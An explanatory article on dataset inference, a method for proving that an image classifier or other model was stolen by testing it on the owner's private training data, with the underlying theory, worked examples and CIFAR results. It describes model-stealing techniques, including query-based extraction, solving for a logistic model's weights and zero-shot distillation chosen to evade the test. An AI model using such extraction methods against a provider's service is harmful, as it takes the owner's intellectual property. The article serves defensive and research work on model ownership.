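# Dataset inference: proving that a model was stolen by testing it on the owner's training data, from image classifiers to self-supervised encoders

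## Model stealing and how owners tried to prove it before 2021

Dataset inference is a method for showing that one machine-learning model was copied from another. The owner of the original model, called the victim in the literature, checks whether a suspect model treats examples from the owner's private training data differently from similar examples outside it. A consistent difference is evidence that the suspect model derives, directly or indirectly, from the victim's data. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) proposed the method for image classifiers in *Dataset Inference*, and later researchers found faults in it and adapted it to other kinds of model. Before 2021, owners had tried to prove theft mainly by hiding marks in their models.

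### What training leaves behind in a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, which are a list of numbers, and returns a score for each class, such as "cat" or "ship". Its answer is the class with the highest score. The scores depend on adjustable numbers inside the model called weights, and there may be millions of them. Training runs labelled examples through the model and changes the weights a little each time, so that the score of the correct label goes up.

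A classifier's possible inputs can be treated as points in space. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each answer, and the border where the answer changes is called the decision boundary. A point's prediction margin is its distance from that boundary. The simplest example is a linear classifier with two classes, labelled −1 and +1. Its score is a weighted sum of the input numbers, f(x) = w·x, and the sign of the score gives the answer. For a point whose correct label is y, the product y·f(x) serves as the margin because it grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary and is negative if the answer is wrong. With weights (2, −1), the input (3, 1) scores 5, while (1, 1.5) scores only 0.5 and is close enough to the boundary that a small change would flip its answer. The boundary of a deep neural network is curved and has no such formula, so researchers estimate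 the margin by altering the input until the answer changes.

Training tends to push the training examples away from the boundary. Each pass over a cat photograph in the training set adjusts the weights so that the "cat" region extends further around that photograph. A similar photograph outside the training set has no direct effect on the boundary. It usually lands in the right region too, because cats resemble each other, but on average it lies a little closer to the boundary. A model overfits when this difference is so large that the model does much better on its training data than on new data of the same kind. Memorisation is a related term for the traces that individual examples leave in the weights, beyond the pattern they share. More training data reduces these effects but does not necessarily remove them. Maini and colleagues found some memorisation even in models trained on ImageNet,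 a benchmark of more than a million photographs.

### Ways to steal a model

Model extraction, which means training a copy on the answers that the victim model gives to queries, is often the cheapest way to steal a model. The thief needs only the access a customer has, which is permission to send inputs to a prediction service and read the outputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated extraction against two commercial services, BigML and Amazon. For models with a logistic output, the attack consisted of solving equations. Such a model returns a probability p, and log(p/(1−p)) equals w·x + b, where x is the input that the attacker chose and w and b are the unknown parameters, so each query gives one linear equation. A model that takes 20 numbers as input has 21 unknowns, and 21 suitable queries are enough to recover it exactly.

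This kind of algebra rarely works on large neural networks, so the thief trains an imitation instead. They collect unlabelled inputs, have the victim model label them, and train their own model on the results. Training works best when the victim model returns the full list of class probabilities, but it also works with only the most likely label.

Other thieves get hold of the weights. An insider can copy the file. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mentions that an outsider can reverse-engineer an application that has the model embedded in it. The owner may also publish the weights for academic use, and someone may sell a product built on them, against the terms. The thief may then fine-tune the model by briefly continuing its training on other data, which changes the weights so that the file no longer matches the original.

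Finally, a thief may take the private training set and train a new model from scratch, perhaps with a different architecture. This model may share no weights with the victim's. Comparing files would therefore catch only a thief who copied the weights, so any general test of ownership has to look at how the suspect model behaves.

AI companies now argue openly over extraction, which they mostly call distillation. That word covers any training of one model on another's outputs, including a company's legitimate use of its own large models to make small ones. OpenAI began raising the matter privately after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and in February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade OpenAI's defences, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Google Threat Intelligence Group's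 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from the same month, describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce the reasoning of Google's Gemini models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. All these accusations come from interested parties, and Anthropic's February attributions rest largely on account metadata, IP addresses and similar records, which an outsider cannot easily check. Testing the suspect model itself would provide a different kind of evidence.

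### Why blocking queries is not enough

An owner can make extraction harder by returning less information. In the 2016 experiments, attacks that used only class labels, without probabilities, were less effective but still potentially harmful. An owner can also look for suspicious patterns of queries and refuse to answer them. But a thief can make their queries look like those of ordinary customers, and Maini and colleagues argue that no owner can prevent every form of stealing without making the model less accurate for legitimate users.

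When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. If a campaign of 151 million exchanges shrank by the same proportion, between 1.5 and 15 million would still get through. Filtering queries also does not stop a thief who already has the weights or the training set.

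Szyller and colleagues describe the alternative as deterrence. The owner accepts that someone will eventually steal the model and prepares to prove the theft afterwards, for instance to an arbitrator, a trusted third party who runs the test.

### Watermarks

For several years, owners who wanted to be able to prove theft usually relied on a watermark, an unusual behaviour that they trained into a model to recognise copies. Maini and colleagues trace the idea to Uchida and colleagues, who embedded watermarks in neural networks in 2017, and to Adi and colleagues, who used them in 2018 as signatures to claim possession.

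One common form uses trigger inputs. Suppose the owner of a ten-class image classifier picks 100 abstract patterns unrelated to the task, assigns each a random class, and trains the model on them along with the real photographs until it returns the assigned labels. Later the owner sends the same patterns to a suspect model. An independent model, built without the victim's model or data, should match about 10 of the labels by chance, give or take 3. A model that matches 60 is almost certainly a copy.

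The mark is strong evidence if it is still there, but the scheme has two weaknesses. First, the owner must build the mark in during training, so a model already in use gets no protection unless the owner retrains it, and the extra task makes the model somewhat less accurate on the real one. Second, and more seriously, the mark may not survive the theft. The trigger patterns are very unlike the photographs the model receives in normal use. A thief who trains a copy on the model's answers to ordinary photographs never sends it a trigger pattern, so the copy doesn't learn the odd labels. A thief who took the weights can fine-tune the model, which may overwrite the mark.

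Watermark designers responded with versions that survive distillation or extraction, but Maini and colleagues note that these reduced the model's performance. In 2022, Szyller and colleagues judged watermarks in general to be brittle, citing work by Lukas and colleagues in which attackers removed them without making the stolen model much less useful.

Fingerprinting methods instead look for a mark that ordinary training leaves in a model and that a thief cannot avoid copying. An obvious candidate is the small difference between a model's behavior on its training data and on held-out data (data from the same source that the owner did not train on), which privacy researchers had already learned to measure.

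### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing whether a particular data point was in a model's training set. It began as an attack. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, anyone who can tell that a given record was in the training set learns that the person was a patient there. In 2017 Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow" classifiers to do this. Roughly, the attacker trains models that imitate the target, knows which points went into training each one, and uses that knowledge to find out how confidence scores differ between points that were in the training set and points that were not. In 2018 Yeom and colleagues examined overfitting as the root cause of the vulnerability. By 2020 researchers had shown that an attack could succeed even when the model returned only labels.

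The margin of a single photograph, though, is weak evidence that the photograph was in the training set. Suppose a suspect model gives held-out photographs an average margin of 5 and training photographs an average margin of 6, and that the margins within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. A photograph with a margin of 6.2 could easily come from either group, since an easy held-out photograph often has a larger margin than a hard training photograph. The best rule is to guess "training" whenever the margin exceeds 5.5, and it is right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. If the model overfitted badly and the averages were 5 and 11, the equivalent rule would be right about 93 percent of the time. Membership inference therefore works well on badly overfitted models and poorly on good ones, which are the models worth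 stealing.

### Pooling the evidence with a t-test

The owner of a stolen model has an advantage over a privacy attacker because the owner has the whole training set and can test many points together. Maini and colleagues formalized this contrast in a theorem. The results for the points are combined with a standard two-sample t-test.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the owner has to discredit. Here it is that the suspect model's average margin on the victim's private training points is no larger than its average margin on held-out points. The test is one-sided because only a larger margin on the private points would point to theft. With m points in each group, the statistic is

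t = (average margin on private points − average margin on held-out points) / √(s₁²/m + s₂²/m),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. The denominator, the standard error, measures how much the difference between the averages would wobble from sample to sample. It shrinks as m grows, which is the entire benefit of pooling.

The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this large if the two true averages were equal. The owner fixes a threshold α in advance, say 0.01, and declares the model stolen only if the p-value falls below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

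The test can make two errors. A false positive is an independent model declared stolen, and α is supposed to cap how often that happens. A false negative is a stolen model that the test fails to flag. The numbers below use the margins from the example above (averages of 5 and 6, standard deviation 2) and α = 0.01.

| Points in each group | Standard error | t, if the sample shows a gap of exactly 1 | p-value | Stolen models missed |
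|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.14 | about 90% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 0.007 | about 45% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 3.54 | 0.0003 | about 12% |

The same gap that was nearly useless for one photograph becomes strong evidence with a hundred. The row for 50 points shows why the last column matters. The gap in the sample must reach about 0.95 to pass the threshold, so when the true gap is 1, nearly half of all samples will fall short. More points would help, but each point the owner uses in the test exposes part of the private training set.

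An owner who tests 100 independent models at α = 0.01 should expect to accuse about one of them wrongly. How far to trust any single accusation also depends on how plausible theft was before the test, so a p-value of 0.007 does not mean there is a 0.7 percent chance that the suspect model was not stolen. The t-test can show that the private points have larger margins than the held-out ones, but the owner can attribute the difference to theft only if the two groups are alike in everything except whether the victim was trained on them. If the private photographs happened to be sharper or easier than the held-out ones, an honest competitor's model would also have larger margins on them, and a larger sample would make the false accusation look more certain.

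## 2021: the argument that training data identifies a copied model

Watermarks tend not to survive model extraction, so Maini and colleagues looked for something a thief could not avoid taking, and chose information from the victim's training data. *Is this model mine?* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021), a plain-language account of the work, argues that most of a model's valuable intellectual property comes from its training data. A thief wants that value, so whether they take the data, the weights or the answers to queries, the copy ends up with information from the victim's training set.

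The victim knows exactly which points were in the training set, while a thief who only sent queries does not. A thief can still try to weaken the evidence, for instance by fine-tuning the copy on other data, but this takes effort and tends to reduce accuracy. Maini and colleagues expect the test to weaken gradually as the thief puts in more effort, and they consider this desirable because the extra effort reduces what the thief gains from stealing.

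The 2021 paper's claim that every copy carries knowledge of the owner's training data rests on experiments. Its proof covers only a very simple classifier, where an owner who holds the whole training set can recognise a model trained on it almost without error.

### The owner's game

The formal definition reverses an earlier game for membership inference. In the version from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), a referee draws a training set from a distribution, trains a model on it and flips a coin. The coin decides whether the referee picks a point from the training set or draws a fresh one from the same distribution. The attacker receives the point and access to the model, and guesses how the coin landed. The attacker's advantage is twice the probability of guessing correctly, minus one, so blind guessing has an advantage of zero.

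In dataset inference the data points are known and the model is the mystery. The referee flips a coin and hands the owner either a classifier trained on the owner's private training set or one trained on samples from the same distribution. The owner works under two limits:

- they may reveal at most m private points;
- they must keep the probability of a false positive below α.

Within these limits, the owner either declares that the suspect model was trained using some of their private knowledge or answers "inconclusive". They win a round only if the model was stolen and they said so. The owner cannot win a round with an independent model, so only α keeps them from accusing every suspect.

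The test cannot prove that a competitor's model was not stolen. An inconclusive result may only mean that the owner revealed too few training points.

A more serious difficulty is deciding which models count as stolen. The definition refers to the victim's "private knowledge", which Maini and colleagues admit is too abstract to define concretely. The game therefore uses the private training set, the part of that knowledge that can be written down. But someone who extracts a model through queries never has access to that set, so the game's stolen models exclude the kind of copy owners worry about most.

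### A classifier small enough to solve by hand

The proofs concern a linear classifier on artificial data. The set-up comes from *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019), which used it to show that a classifier can do well on new data while a standard family of mathematical bounds fails to explain why.

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input x has two parts. The signal part x₁ equals y·u, where u is a fixed list of K numbers, so it determines the label. The noise part x₂ consists of D numbers drawn independently of the label and of each other from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The private training set has m such points.

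The classifier computes f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ and answers with the sign. Its weights start at zero. Training goes through the points once, and at each point moves the weights in the direction that increases y·f(x) fastest, with a step size of 1. That direction is y·x, so each point simply adds y·x to the weights:

w₁ ← w₁ + y·x₁

w₂ ← w₂ + y·x₂

Since x₁ = y·u and y² = 1, every training point adds the same u to the signal weights, which end up as w₁ = m·u. Each point also adds its noise multiplied by its label, z = y·x₂, to the noise weights, which end up as w₂ = z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m. The signal weights hold the pattern that the classes share, and the noise weights hold what is left over from the noise in this particular training set.

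A tiny case shows the arithmetic. Take one signal number with u = 1, two noise numbers, and three training points.

| Point | Label y | Input x | Adds y·x to the weights | Margin y·f(x) after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | (1, 0.5, −1) | (1, 0.5, −1) | 4.5 |
| B | −1 | (−1, 1, 0.5) | (1, −1, −0.5) | 2.5 |
| C | +1 | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | 4.0 |

The weights are (3, 1, −1). New points have an average margin of 3, because their signal contributes 3 and their noise averages zero. The three training points have an average margin of 3.67, but point B has a smaller margin than the average new point, even though the classifier trained on it.

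### Why training points have larger margins

For any point, the margin is

y·f(x) = m·|u|² + w₂·z,

where |u|² is the sum of the squares of u. The first term is the same for every point. All the difference between training points and new ones lies in w₂·z.

If the point is new, its noise z is independent of everything in w₂, and w₂·z averages zero. If the point is the j-th training point, then w₂ contains z_j itself, and

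w₂·z_j = |z_j|² + (the products of z_j with the noise of the other m − 1 points).

The products average zero, as before. The square is a sum of D squared noise numbers, each of which averages σ², so it averages Dσ². The expected margin is therefore exactly Dσ² larger on training points than on new points, which is Theorem 1.

The gap doesn't depend on m or on the strength of the signal, but its relative size does. Suppose that u has length 1, σ = 1, m = 50,000 and D = 900. The average margin is then 50,000 for new points and 50,900 for training points, a difference of less than 2 percent. This classifier gets practically every new point right, so it does not overfit in the ordinary sense.

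### One point against the whole set

Whether anyone can detect the gap depends on how much margins vary. Each of the D entries of w₂ is a sum of m noise numbers, so its variance is mσ². For a point outside the training set, multiplying each entry by the matching entry of z and adding up the D products gives a variance of mDσ⁴, or a standard deviation of σ²√(mD). The standard deviation for training points is almost the same. With the numbers above, the standard deviation is about 6,700 and the gap is 900.

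A membership attacker must decide from a single point whether it was in the training data. The halfway rule from the earlier example, which guesses "training" for any margin above the midpoint of the two averages, is right with probability Φ(½√(D/m)), where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below s. For m = 50,000 and D = 900, that probability is 0.527, barely better than chance.

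Maini and colleagues state the result, their Theorem 2, with a slightly different formula, 1 − Φ(−√(D/2m)). For their own example, which uses the same m and D, this formula gives 0.538, but they print 0.526, which fits the 0.5267 given by the halfway rule. Their formula gives a higher value because the proof bounds the attacker's success from above by the probability that a random training point has a larger margin than a random new point, and the theorem then presents this upper bound as the success rate itself. The bound is higher because comparing two points is easier than judging one alone. The conclusion holds with either formula, since both fall towards 0.5 as m grows.

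A cleverer attacker could not do much better. Apart from the factor m, the noise weights are the average of m Gaussian vectors. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* that an attacker who sees such an average and knows the whole distribution can succeed only if the number of dimensions is at least comparable to the number of points. With 900 dimensions and 50,000 points, even full access to the weights is of little use. Membership inference is easy in Nagarajan and Kolter's original set-up, where D is much larger than m. With D = 16m, the halfway rule is right 98 percent of the time.

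The owner does not have to judge one point. In Theorem 3 they average the margins of all m private points, average the margins of m fresh points, and take the difference. Averaging m values divides the standard deviation by √m:

σ²√(mD) / √m = σ²√D.

The m has cancelled. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ²√(2D). For an independent model the difference centres on 0, and for a stolen one it centres on Dσ². The owner sets the threshold halfway, at Dσ²/2, which is √D/(2√2) standard deviations from either centre. The probability of a correct verdict is therefore

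1 − Φ(−√D/(2√2)).

With D = 900 the threshold lies 10.6 standard deviations away, and the chance of a wrong verdict is about 10⁻²⁶.

A larger training set makes each point's trace fainter, because w₂ contains more of other points' noise, but it also gives the owner more points to average, and the two effects offset each other. An exact identity makes this easier to see. The average of w₂·z_j over the training set is w₂·w₂/m, because the z_j add up to w₂. This average can never be negative, because w₂·w₂ is a sum of squares. In the three-point example it is (1 + 1)/3 = 0.67, exactly the excess in the table. The identity also shows that the proof slightly understates the spread. For a stolen model the variance of the difference is 3Dσ⁴ rather than 2Dσ⁴, so the threshold is 8.7 standard deviations away instead of 10.6, and the chance of missing the theft is still far below one in a trillion.

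| Training points m (D = 900) | One point, halfway rule | One point, Theorem 2 formula | All m points, Theorem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.691 | 0.760 | almost 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.584 | 0.618 | almost 1 |
| 50,000 | 0.527 | 0.538 | almost 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.506 | 0.508 | almost 1 |

Neither success probability depends on σ, because the gap and the spread grow by the same factor as σ increases. The contrast between the columns also appears in *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of language models that treats the membership of a single text as close to undetectable and pooling weak signals over a dataset as a much easier problem.

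### What the linear model leaves out

In the game, m is the number of private points that the owner reveals, but in the theorems it is the size of the training set. Theorem 3 makes the two equal. In the worked example, the owner sends all 50,000 private points to the suspect model, along with 50,000 fresh ones, which would give away the data the owner is trying to protect. An owner who reveals only a few points divides the spread by a much smaller number, so m no longer cancels. Szyller and colleagues later worked out the resulting error rate.

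Szyller and colleagues also object to the role of D. In Theorem 3, the test becomes nearly certain to succeed as D grows, but more noise dimensions also make the classifier worse. They show that if the signal is weak, with u of length at most 1/√m and σ² above 1/(10√m), accuracy on new points cannot exceed Φ(10/√D). With 1,000 noise dimensions the ceiling is 62 percent. With 10 it is 99.9 percent, but the formula in Theorem 3 then gives a success rate of only 87 percent, even if the owner reveals everything. With a signal this weak, an owner cannot have both a good model and a reliable test. The assumption is strong, however, because it requires a weaker signal for a larger training set, so collecting more data does not raise the ceiling. If the signal has a fixed strength, as in the example with u of length 1, the conflict disappears once m is large enough.

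The thief wants w₁, which does the classifying, but the owner's test detects w₂, which does not help classification. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that the classifier still has a small error on new data with w₂ set to zero. A thief who set it to zero would keep the accuracy, but every point would have the same margin and the owner's test would be inconclusive. The claim that an accurate copy must also contain the evidence is therefore false in the model that the rest of the argument relies on. It may still hold in practice, because a deep network mixes the shared pattern and the leftovers in the same weights, and a thief has no simple way to separate them.

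Theft through queries raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a thief collects their own inputs, asks the victim's linear classifier for labels only, and gets correct labels for all of them. An honest competitor who labelled the same inputs by hand would have identical training data, and the one-pass rule would give them identical weights. No test could tell the two models apart. A thief who sees only labels can get information about the private training set only through the classifier's mistakes. A thief who receives numerical scores can solve for the weights, as in the 2016 attacks on commercial services. The copy is then the victim's own model, and Theorem 3 applies in full.

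Extraction of deep networks lies somewhere between these cases, and Maini and colleagues studied it only by experiment. Later work on distillation gives some independent support. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) attacked "student" models trained on a "teacher" model's outputs, and found that distillation alone gave the teacher's training data only limited privacy. The paper explains this by showing that membership inference can work without querying any actual training point, as long as the attacker uses inputs whose predictions depend heavily on the training data. The attacks were strongest when the student's and the teacher's data were similar. So a model's answers to queries pass on some information about individual training points, though how much depends on which queries the thief makes.

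Maini and colleagues argue that deep networks should be easier to recognise than linear models because larger models memorise more. This is plausible, but it rests on findings about membership inference, not on a proof. The one-pass rule also pushes equally hard on every point, whereas the usual training objective for classifiers pushes less on a point once the model answers it confidently. For real training, nobody can derive the gap between training points and new points from a formula.

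An experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter suggests that the same mechanism occurs in neural networks. They trained a network with one wide hidden layer to separate points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. They then moved each training point radially onto the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of these moved points, although it made few errors on random new ones. Around each training point, the region assigned to its class had apparently extended as far as the other sphere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large deep networks generally learn a simple overall boundary with many tiny distortions specific to the training set, which is the same division as between w₁ and w₂.

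An owner or a thief might also train with differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit how much any one record can influence the model. Yeom and colleagues proved that the attacker's advantage in the membership game is then at most e^ε − 1, where a smaller ε means stricter privacy. Maini and colleagues suspected that dataset inference would survive levels of ε that defeat membership inference, but did not test this. The linear model is consistent with their view. At ε = 0.06, the attacker's advantage can be at most about 6 percent. In the worked example it is only 5 percent, yet the owner succeeds almost every time by pooling evidence from many points. A limit on what one point reveals therefore still allows a strong signal from 50,000 points, though it does not guarantee one.

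## 2021: the test for image classifiers and its results

For deep networks, Maini and colleagues measure the margin experimentally in three stages. First, the owner measures how much they must change each image before the suspect model's answer changes. A small regression model then turns these distances into one score per image. Finally, a t-test compares the scores of private training images with those of held-out images.

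### Measuring distance with the weights

MinGD is a method for owners who can read the suspect model's weights. Maini and colleagues imagine a dispute in which both sides give their models to an arbitrator.

Suppose the suspect model classifies an image as "cat". MinGD searches for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the model classify it as "ship", then the smallest for "dog", and so on through the classes. It uses the model's weights to find which small change moves the image towards the target class fastest, makes that change, and repeats both steps until the model outputs the target class or 500 steps have passed. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the result is always a valid image.

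MinGD measures the size of a change in three ways. The L1 distance adds up the changes to all the pixel values, the L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. If one value changes by 3 and another by 4, the distances are 7, 5 and 4. With ten classes, this gives 30 numbers per image. For a model with 100 classes, Maini and colleagues limit the search to the ten classes that the model considers most likely, so each image still gives 30 numbers.

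### Measuring distance with labels only

An owner who suspects a commercial service usually cannot see its weights, so Blind Walk uses only the labels that the service returns. The owner picks a random pattern of noise, adds it to the image in growing steps, and asks for a label after each step. When the label changes, the owner records how far the altered image is from the original.

The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) shows why this distance tracks the margin. The point (3, 1) scored 5 and the point (1, 1.5) scored 0.5. Each step of (−0.1, 0.1) lowers the score by 0.3, so the classifier's answer changes at step 17 for the first point and at step 2 for the second. A walk in the opposite direction raises the score at every step and never changes the answer, so Blind Walk stops after 50 steps and the owner repeats it in many directions.

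Maini and colleagues use 30 walks per image. Ten draw noise from a uniform distribution, ten from a Gaussian and ten from a Laplace distribution, which produces large values more often than a Gaussian does. They measure each walk's length with L∞ for uniform noise, L2 for Gaussian and L1 for Laplace, which again gives a list of 30 numbers. In experiments by Szyller and colleagues, the walks added noise averaging about 0.12 of a pixel's full range, or roughly 30 of the 255 brightness levels.

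*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), which Papernot co-authored, had used a similar idea. It added Gaussian noise to a point and measured how often the model still classified it correctly. Even this crude estimate of the distance to the decision boundary gave nearly comparable attacks. Blind Walk also uses noise to estimate this distance, but records where along each direction the model's answer first changes.

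### From thirty distances to one score

The owner now needs to combine each image's 30 distances into a single number, but doesn't know in advance which distances matter most. A two-layer regression model, the confidence regressor, learns this from the victim model, the only one whose training set the owner knows for certain. The owner computes the distances on that model for private images and for unseen public ones, and trains the regressor to score the two groups as differently as possible. The owner then applies the regressor, without further training, to distances measured on the suspect model.

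This step assumes that a copy resembles the victim model closely enough for the same regressor to work on both. A thief's smaller network may, for instance, have shorter distances for every image, which would tend to shift the regressor's scores in the same direction for both private and held-out images. The owner can remove much of this shift by comparing the two groups on the same model, but not by comparing the suspect model's scores with the victim model's.

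The 2021 sources use opposite scoring conventions. Private images get lower scores than public ones in the paper's experiments, but should score higher according to Maini and colleagues' slides and plain-language account. The numbers below follow the second convention, in which a higher score means that an image looks more like part of the training set. The effect size Δμ is the average score of the private images minus the average score of the held-out images, so a positive Δμ points to theft. The regressor uses the tanh function, which keeps scores between −1 and 1. This is consistent with the published Δμ values, none of which exceeds 2.

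### The t-test, repeated a hundred times

The last stage applies the one-sided t-test to scores instead of margins. Maini and colleagues use "more than 99 percent confidence" to mean a p-value below 0.01.

With only ten images per group, the result depends heavily on which images the owner picks. In their experiments, Maini and colleagues therefore ran every test 100 times on randomly drawn images and combined the p-values with the harmonic mean, which is 100 divided by the sum of the 100 values of 1/p. This mean gives most weight to the smallest values. If 99 draws give p = 0.5 and one gives p = 0.0001, the harmonic mean is 100/(198 + 10,000) = 0.0098, just under the 1 percent threshold. A single very low p-value can therefore decide the result, but 100 independent tests of an innocent model would produce a p-value of 0.0001 or lower only about 1 percent of the time.

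But the repetition makes "ten revealed images" hard to interpret. If every draw came from the whole private training set, the 100 draws used up to 1,000 private images. An owner who reveals ten images in a real dispute gets one draw, and its p-value would usually be larger than the harmonic mean, because a few draws with very small p-values pull that mean down.

### What a test costs

Maini and colleagues report that Blind Walk needs fewer than 30,000 queries for 100 data points. With 30 walks per point, that is 3,000 walks, which can average only about ten steps each. Each walk is limited to 50 steps, so the worst case is 150,000 queries. For the average to stay at ten, no more than a fifth of the walks can reach the limit.

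A suspect model that resists noise takes more steps to test. When Szyller and colleagues raised the limit from 50 steps to 100 in tests that included such models, the average noise rose from 0.12 to 0.33, presumably because many of the walks had not finished by step 50.

Still, 30,000 queries is far fewer than the 500,000 images that the thief asked the victim model to label in the CIFAR experiments. Testing with ten private and ten held-out images takes only about 6,000 queries if walks average ten steps. Maini and colleagues found that ten distances per image, instead of 30, were enough to reach p = 0.01 for most kinds of theft. They say this saves a third of the queries, but going from 30 walks to ten saves two thirds.

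Exposing private images is a bigger concern for the owner than making queries, because whoever runs the suspect service can keep every image it receives. All the walks for one image start from the same picture, so extra walks require more queries but expose nothing new. However, once the owner had about ten distances per image, testing a new image gave much more evidence than further walks from an old one. For most kinds of theft, the owner could get the p-value below 0.01 with fewer than 50 private images, and often with 20 to 40.

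### Six thefts on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100

The main experiments used CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two benchmark collections of 60,000 small colour photographs each, with 10 and 100 classes. The 50,000 training photographs in each served as the private training set, and the 10,000 test photographs served as the held-out data. The victim model was a 28-layer WideResNet, a type of deep image classifier.

Maini and colleagues then stole it in six ways.

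- Two thieves had the private training set. One used it to distil the victim model into a smaller network. The other trained a different architecture from scratch.
- Two thieves had the victim model's weights but not its data. One fine-tuned the model for five passes over public images, using the victim model's own predictions as labels. The other used "zero-shot" distillation. This thief synthesises images on which the copy and the victim model disagree as much as possible, and trains the copy on the victim model's answers, so no real photograph is involved. Maini and colleagues chose this attack specifically to evade their test.
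- Two thieves had only query access, and sent the 500,000 images mentioned above. One received just the most likely label for each image, and the other received a score for every class.

For comparison, the tests also included the victim model itself, as if someone had copied the file, and a control model meant to be independent. The table gives the effect size Δμ for ten revealed private images, with the p-value in brackets. The theft p-values are rounded to powers of ten.

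| Suspect model | CIFAR10, MinGD | CIFAR10, Blind Walk | CIFAR100, MinGD | CIFAR100, Blind Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model itself | 0.838 (10⁻⁴) | 1.823 (10⁻⁴²) | 1.219 (10⁻¹⁶) | 1.967 (10⁻⁴⁴) |
| Distilled on private data | 0.586 (10⁻⁴) | 0.778 (10⁻⁵) | 0.362 (10⁻²) | 1.098 (10⁻⁵) |
| New architecture, private data | 0.645 (10⁻⁴) | 1.400 (10⁻¹⁰) | 1.016 (10⁻⁶) | 1.471 (10⁻¹⁴) |
| Zero-shot distillation | 0.371 (10⁻²) | 0.406 (10⁻²) | 0.466 (10⁻²) | 0.405 (10⁻²) |
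| Fine-tuned copy | 0.832 (10⁻⁵) | 1.839 (10⁻²⁷) | 1.047 (10⁻⁷) | 1.423 (10⁻¹⁰) |
| Queries, labels only | 0.475 (10⁻³) | 1.006 (10⁻⁴) | 0.270 (10⁻²) | 0.107 (10⁻¹) |
| Queries, all class scores | 0.563 (10⁻³) | 1.048 (10⁻⁴) | 0.385 (10⁻²) | 0.184 (10⁻¹) |
| Control | 0.103 (1) | −0.397 (0.675) | −0.242 (0.545) | −1.793 (1) |

The test did best against thieves who kept the weights or retrained on the private data. Fine-tuning often erases a watermark, but it made almost no difference to this test on CIFAR10, where Δμ with Blind Walk was 1.839 for the fine-tuned copy and 1.823 for the victim model. Maini and colleagues explain that fine-tuning does not remove what the model learned from all of its private data.

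Of the 24 tests of stolen models, 15 gave a p-value of 10⁻³ or less. Another seven are listed as 10⁻², a rounded figure that could be on either side of a 0.01 threshold. These seven include all four tests of zero-shot distillation, so the attack designed to evade the test nearly succeeded when the owner revealed only ten images.

The remaining two are clear failures at ten images. On CIFAR100, Blind Walk gave p-values of about 0.1 for both kinds of theft by query, which an owner would have to report as inconclusive. With more images, the test can reach the 1 percent level. For the thief who received all class scores, this took about 40 private images with Blind Walk and about 20 with MinGD. An owner with a public service would also care most about thefts by query.

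Maini and colleagues expected label-only extraction to be hard to detect, since the thief uses the victim model only to label their own images, which leaks less private knowledge. But that doesn't explain why the theft was so much harder to detect on CIFAR100 than on CIFAR10. One possible reason is that, for both datasets, Maini and colleagues chose the thief's 500,000 images from a larger collection by taking those closest to CIFAR10. The CIFAR100 thief was therefore querying the victim model with images chosen to resemble a different dataset, and may have learned little about how the model behaves near its private images. Jagielski and colleagues later found that attacks on distilled models work best when the two training sets are similar, which fits this explanation. The table doesn't give the accuracy of the copies, so the ones that were hardest to detect may also have been poor copies.

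The victim model is certainly easier to recognise than a distilled copy, but the smallest p-values are a poor measure of how much easier, and the effect sizes are a better guide. A t-test on 20 scores needs a t statistic in the hundreds to give p = 10⁻⁴². With a Δμ of 1.823, the scores within each group would have to differ from one another by only about 0.005, which can happen if nearly all the scores in a draw are at one end or the other of the tanh range. The p-values from the 100 draws are also combined by harmonic mean, so a single draw with p = 10⁻⁴⁴ is enough to produce a combined value of 10⁻⁴², whatever the p-values of the other 99.

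### The control

The control is the weakest part of the experiment. Private and held-out images should lie about equally far from the decision boundaries of a model unrelated to the victim, so its Δμ should be close to zero. On CIFAR100 with Blind Walk it was −1.793, almost as large as the victim model's 1.967 but with the opposite sign. Szyller and colleagues later pointed out that this was likely because the control had trained on the same held-out images that the owner used to fit the regressor, so those images lay further from its boundaries.

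A control like this can hardly produce a false positive. When Szyller and colleagues used a cleaner control, the test wrongly identified models as stolen when they were not. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment in *Holmes* (2025), the test was wrong in every case.

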